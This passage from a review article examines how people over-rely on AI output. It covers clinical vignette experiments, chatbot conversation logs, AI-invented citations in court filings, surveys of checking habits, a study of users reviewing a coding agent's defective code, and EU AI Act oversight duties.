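The accuracy of such a rating depends on how well the other models spot errors, and planted errors may be unusually easy for them to spot. A researcher can plant an error in a case that language models normally get right. When a model makes a mistake by itself, the case may be difficult or misleading enough that other models get it wrong too. They might then give the wrong recommendation a green light, and doctors might trust it more than they would have with no rating.

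### Doubts and outcomes that did not change decisions

A cue that makes people doubt advice is not enough if they accept the advice anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and nine doctors each assess 21 written cases, 11 of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

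Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.0 and a response criterion of about −0.5, so participants could distinguish right from wrong to some extent but leaned towards acceptance. Before learning the answer, they also rated each recommendation on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. Wrong recommendations scored 0.77 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale, which suggests that participants doubted them more on average. The averages do not show whether the people who accepted a particular error had doubted it.

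This was a small pilot study whose participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own professions. Most were nurses, who may have had little practice making these diagnoses. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Excluding those, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of right ones.

Doctors in another study kept following an AI when their patients' outcomes contradicted it. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 223 doctors online, 105 for one experiment and 118 for a second. Küper's 223 dermatologists were a different group. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less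 sensitive.

The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered whether or not they took the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: received the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: doctors' rating of its effectiveness (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
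| Second experiment: received the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: doctors' rating of its effectiveness (0 to 100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led doctors to withhold a useful drug from some patients. If doctors had treated the supposedly less sensitive patients as often as the others, about five more of every 30 would have recovered.

By following the labels, doctors also made them look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the patients labeled sensitive, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To discover that the labels were wrong, a doctor would have had to compare only the treated patients, whose recovery rate was 70% in both groups.

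In the second experiment, the doctors also came to believe that a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, in which people who often give a treatment and often see patients recover conclude that the treatment caused the recoveries. On average, the doctors left only six or seven of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients untreated, so they saw few of them recover without the drug.

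In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people learned from feedback to distrust a bad adviser, perhaps because they saw the correct answer each time. One patient's recovery cannot show that a label was wrong, because some patients recover without the drug and some who take it do not recover. Many medical outcomes are ambiguous in this way, so doctors may need to compare many cases to detect a faulty system.

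Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors could not draw on their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented, and they did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. But after seeing 60 outcomes, they had enough evidence to judge the drug's effectiveness more accurately than they did. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in the general public, which suggests that medical training gave these doctors little advantage in learning from outcomes.

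### What simulated cases leave out

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would normally tolerate. Its advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and in Qazi and colleagues' trials that contained errors, it was wrong for half of the cases. Sánchez notes that the mammography figure far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. The total harm in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate the total harm in a hospital. Doctors may also accept a larger share of the AI's errors in a hospital, since people tend to check less when errors are rare.

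A written case also supplies facts that a doctor with a real patient would have to gather by deciding what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed texts or structured tasks instead of consultations that unfold over time. In a real consultation, a wrong suggestion could do more damage by leading the doctor to stop asking questions too soon. But a doctor who has doubts can also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day, which most of these experiments did not allow.

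In practice, doctors often neither fully accept nor fully reject a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting on it. These responses might prevent harm from a partly wrong recommendation, but an experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" can't record them.

The doctors also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. They might take more care at work, where errors can injure patients and lead to lawsuits, but they have less time and more interruptions there. Qazi and colleagues' first trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with nothing else to attend to.

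Finally, scores on simulated cases don't measure how much harm a doctor's mistakes would do to patients. A wrong first diagnosis might be harmless if a test corrects it the next morning, or fatal if it delays cancer treatment by a year. Two doctors who accept the same number of wrong recommendations can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on which ones they accept and whether anyone catches the mistakes in time.

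## Evidence from everyday use

In everyday use, researchers don't plant errors, so they usually don't know which outputs were wrong. They can still study what people type after reading a chatbot's answer, which AI-invented citations reach a court, and how people say they check outputs.

### Conversation logs

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from 98,007 conversations. Each exchange consisted of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Nearly two-thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The rest came from WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers record their conversations with ChatGPT.

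A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" "Challenging" meant saying that the answer was wrong or proposing a different one. "Accepting" meant carrying on without visibly doing either. The fourth group covered exchanges in which the chatbot had made no checkable claim or the user did not respond to it. Excluding that group, users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 exchanges and carried on in the rest.

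The 28.7% is approximate. A human who reviewed a sample of the labels disagreed with 19% of the "accepting" ones. If all of those messages were really checks or challenges, users questioned about 40% of the answers.

Neither figure gives an over-reliance rate, because nobody established which answers were wrong.

Biswas and Lin also compared answers with a particular feature to otherwise similar answers without it. In the table, 1.83 means that the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.83 times as high when the chatbot refused part of a request.

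| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to check | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mention of research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

These are correlations, and some have obvious explanations other than vigilance. Someone who objects to a refusal usually does so because they want an answer, not because they have caught a mistake. Chatbots may also attach disclaimers mostly to answers to medical or legal questions, which people would check carefully anyway.

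Expressions of uncertainty had a surprisingly weak association with questioning, given that "I'm not sure, but" changed people's behaviour in a randomised experiment. The association may have been weak partly because Biswas and Lin's software searched for phrases such as "may be", which often express no real doubt about the answer.

The subject of the conversation predicted users' responses somewhat better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Programmers can run code to see whether it fails, but people who ask for a cover letter have no such test.

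Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one. Most of this gap reflects conversations in which users challenged answers often throughout, rather than users becoming warier after discovering an error. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the exchanges within each conversation, about three-quarters of the gap remained.

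### What a log leaves out

A user who does not comment on an answer may have checked it elsewhere. The logs do not record whether people opened a link, searched the web, ran the code or asked a colleague. If Moffatt had read the airline's actual rule in another browser tab and then asked the chatbot about baggage, his message would have counted as acceptance of the earlier answer.

The logs also omit what happened after the last answer in each conversation, because an exchange requires another message from the user. Some people stop there to use the answer, while others notice an error and give up on the chatbot.

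Checking in the conversation is no proof of success either. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about *Varghese* would have counted as checking.

Many users may have had little other information to rely on. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% figure is too high, because about a third of the phrases the software flagged in a small sample were not appeals to authority. The 1.3% figure may be too low, because the saved conversations do not always include the sources users saw on screen.

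### Invented citations in court

Court filings show some of the AI errors that people passed on. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In most entries, a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, usually a citation to a case that does not exist. The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

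The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. That pace would produce about 200 for the full quarter, but some of the drop may be due to a delay in finding recent decisions.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that is no longer new. The count alone cannot separate these explanations.

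Models have not improved steadily on this task. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote legal documents like those that had got people into trouble. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong in this way, a higher rate than an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both.

Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that counts of such cases include only those in which someone caught the error and a court reported it. The database would miss an invented citation that neither the judge nor the other side looked up.

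It is hard to say whether lawyers or people representing themselves are more at risk. In June 2026, about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. Of the 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 64% involved people representing themselves, 18% involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not establish how often each group makes such errors. Calculating that would require knowing how many filings each group prepared with AI.

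### The missing denominator

An acceptance rate for invented citations would be:

Acceptance rate = invented citations filed ÷ invented citations that AI gave to people preparing filings

The database includes an unknown share of the invented citations that users accepted and doesn't record how many their chatbots gave them, so it can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. Suppose that AI users filed 5,000 invented citations in a year. The court records would look the same whether chatbots had given them 6,250, of which they accepted 80%, or 500,000, of which they accepted 1%.

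Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises three law scholars' research on millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of all citations in the filings were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, and the researchers detected no spike after its release.

AI may still have invented many citations. If one citation in 1,000 were an AI invention, the share of defective citations would rise only from 6.0% to 6.1%, which would be easy to miss. Sobel, Liu and Park also found it very difficult to distinguish AI inventions from human mistakes at this scale. Their 6% rate excludes any bad citations that AI users noticed and removed.

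Researchers have studied scientific papers in a similar way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate of untraceable references from before language models were in use as a baseline for ordinary mistakes, and attributes any later excess to AI. This method can estimate how many invented references reached print without judging each one, but it too misses those authors caught before publication.

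### A firm that trained its lawyers

In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained material invented by AI. The firm listed around three dozen errors, including several passages attributed to real cases that do not contain them, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

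Sullivan & Cromwell had given its lawyers far more than a general warning. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the firm's letter to the judge, which says lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to AI tools. The firm tracks completion. The modules cover invented cases and inaccurate quotations, and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify an AI output breaks the firm's rules.

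Nobody has said publicly which AI tool produced the errors. Anyone who used one of the firm's own tools should have completed the training, but someone who used an outside tool might not have.

The firm's own reviewers also missed the errors, which opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found. Boies Schiller had made a similar apology earlier in the year, after its lawyers missed invented material that a lawyer from another firm had put into a joint filing. Like LoDuca in *Mata*, these reviewers received the text from a colleague, not a chatbot.

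The case shows that mandatory training and a second reader can both fail on the same document. It does not show that the training was useless, because it may have led the firm's lawyers to catch hundreds of other invented citations that never became news.

### Who has to check

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answer because the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website.

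Blanchard and colleagues infer that disclosing the possibility of error gives an organisation only limited protection. This inference is reasonable, but the dispute concerned a correct page elsewhere on the site, so it is unclear how a prominent warning beside the answer would have affected the result. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

Courts have been stricter with lawyers, whom they expect to verify what they file. The two positions are consistent, because both times responsibility fell on whoever passed the AI's output to someone else, whether that was an airline answering a customer or a lawyer filing with a judge. Courts have often been gentler with people who represent themselves. In the entries that Charlotin logged in spring 2026, these people mostly received warnings, while lawyers more often had to pay fines or take courses.

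### How people say they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% knew that models can invent things and 68% said they had experienced it. About half said this had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust.

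Some participants said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the answer completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when it had to be right.

People can report only the errors they notice. More than half of those who had encountered an invented answer said they recognised it by its poor quality, which suggests that they would miss a polished one. A few participants seem to have learned about the problem from the survey, which included an example. One of them was alarmed because they had already used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, and they may have accepted several errors without noticing.

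Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly checked AI-generated content.

The EY figure and the 28.7% in the conversation logs measure different things, although they look similar. EY counted people who said they checked regularly, while Biswas and Lin counted answers that users visibly questioned. Someone who never questions a chatbot but looks everything up afterwards would count as a checker in the survey and as accepting every answer in the logs.

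### Overseeing agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as writing, running and correcting code, so its user may see only the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without carefully evaluating it, then observed 36 other people working with a coding agent.

The interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or after the AI had done well several times. One watched YouTube while the agent worked, and another rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Some had decided not to check, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One interviewee became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

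In the experiment, each participant used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden defect but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

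Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39%) and handed over defective code in the other 43 cases. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in fixing the defects.

| What participants did | Tasks with a hidden defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
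| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Then fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps.

These participants could truthfully have told a survey that they had checked the agent's work on 92% of the tasks, but many of the checks had little chance of finding the defect. In 23 cases, participants did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code.

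One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. Most participants who missed a defect were already checking, so they needed guidance on what to test rather than a reminder to check.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them think they had been more thorough. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, because those who generally reported more thoroughness did not generally check more.

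Successful participants also spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

Programming skill seems to have mattered more than how often people used agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

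After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence hardly changed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the effect fades this quickly, it is shorter-lived than in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulator study, where students kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses after a single failure.

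The 39% figure comes from short exercises with planted defects, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The figure covers only defective code, so it does not show whether people who caught more defects also spent more time looking for problems in correct code.

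### Disclaimers and legal duties

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou reported in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) that the share of language-model answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. They counted only disclaimers in the answers themselves, not the permanent notices that some products display below the chat window. Randomised tests of general warnings have had mixed results, so it is uncertain how much protection users have lost.

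The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses some of these problems. Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override an output. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

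Under the original timetable, the literacy duty applied from February 2025 and most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and replacing organisations' literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy training. The dates in the 2024 text may therefore not show which duties apply in late 2026.

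Neither Article 4 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could train its staff and make them aware of automation bias without ever testing whether they notice a planted error.
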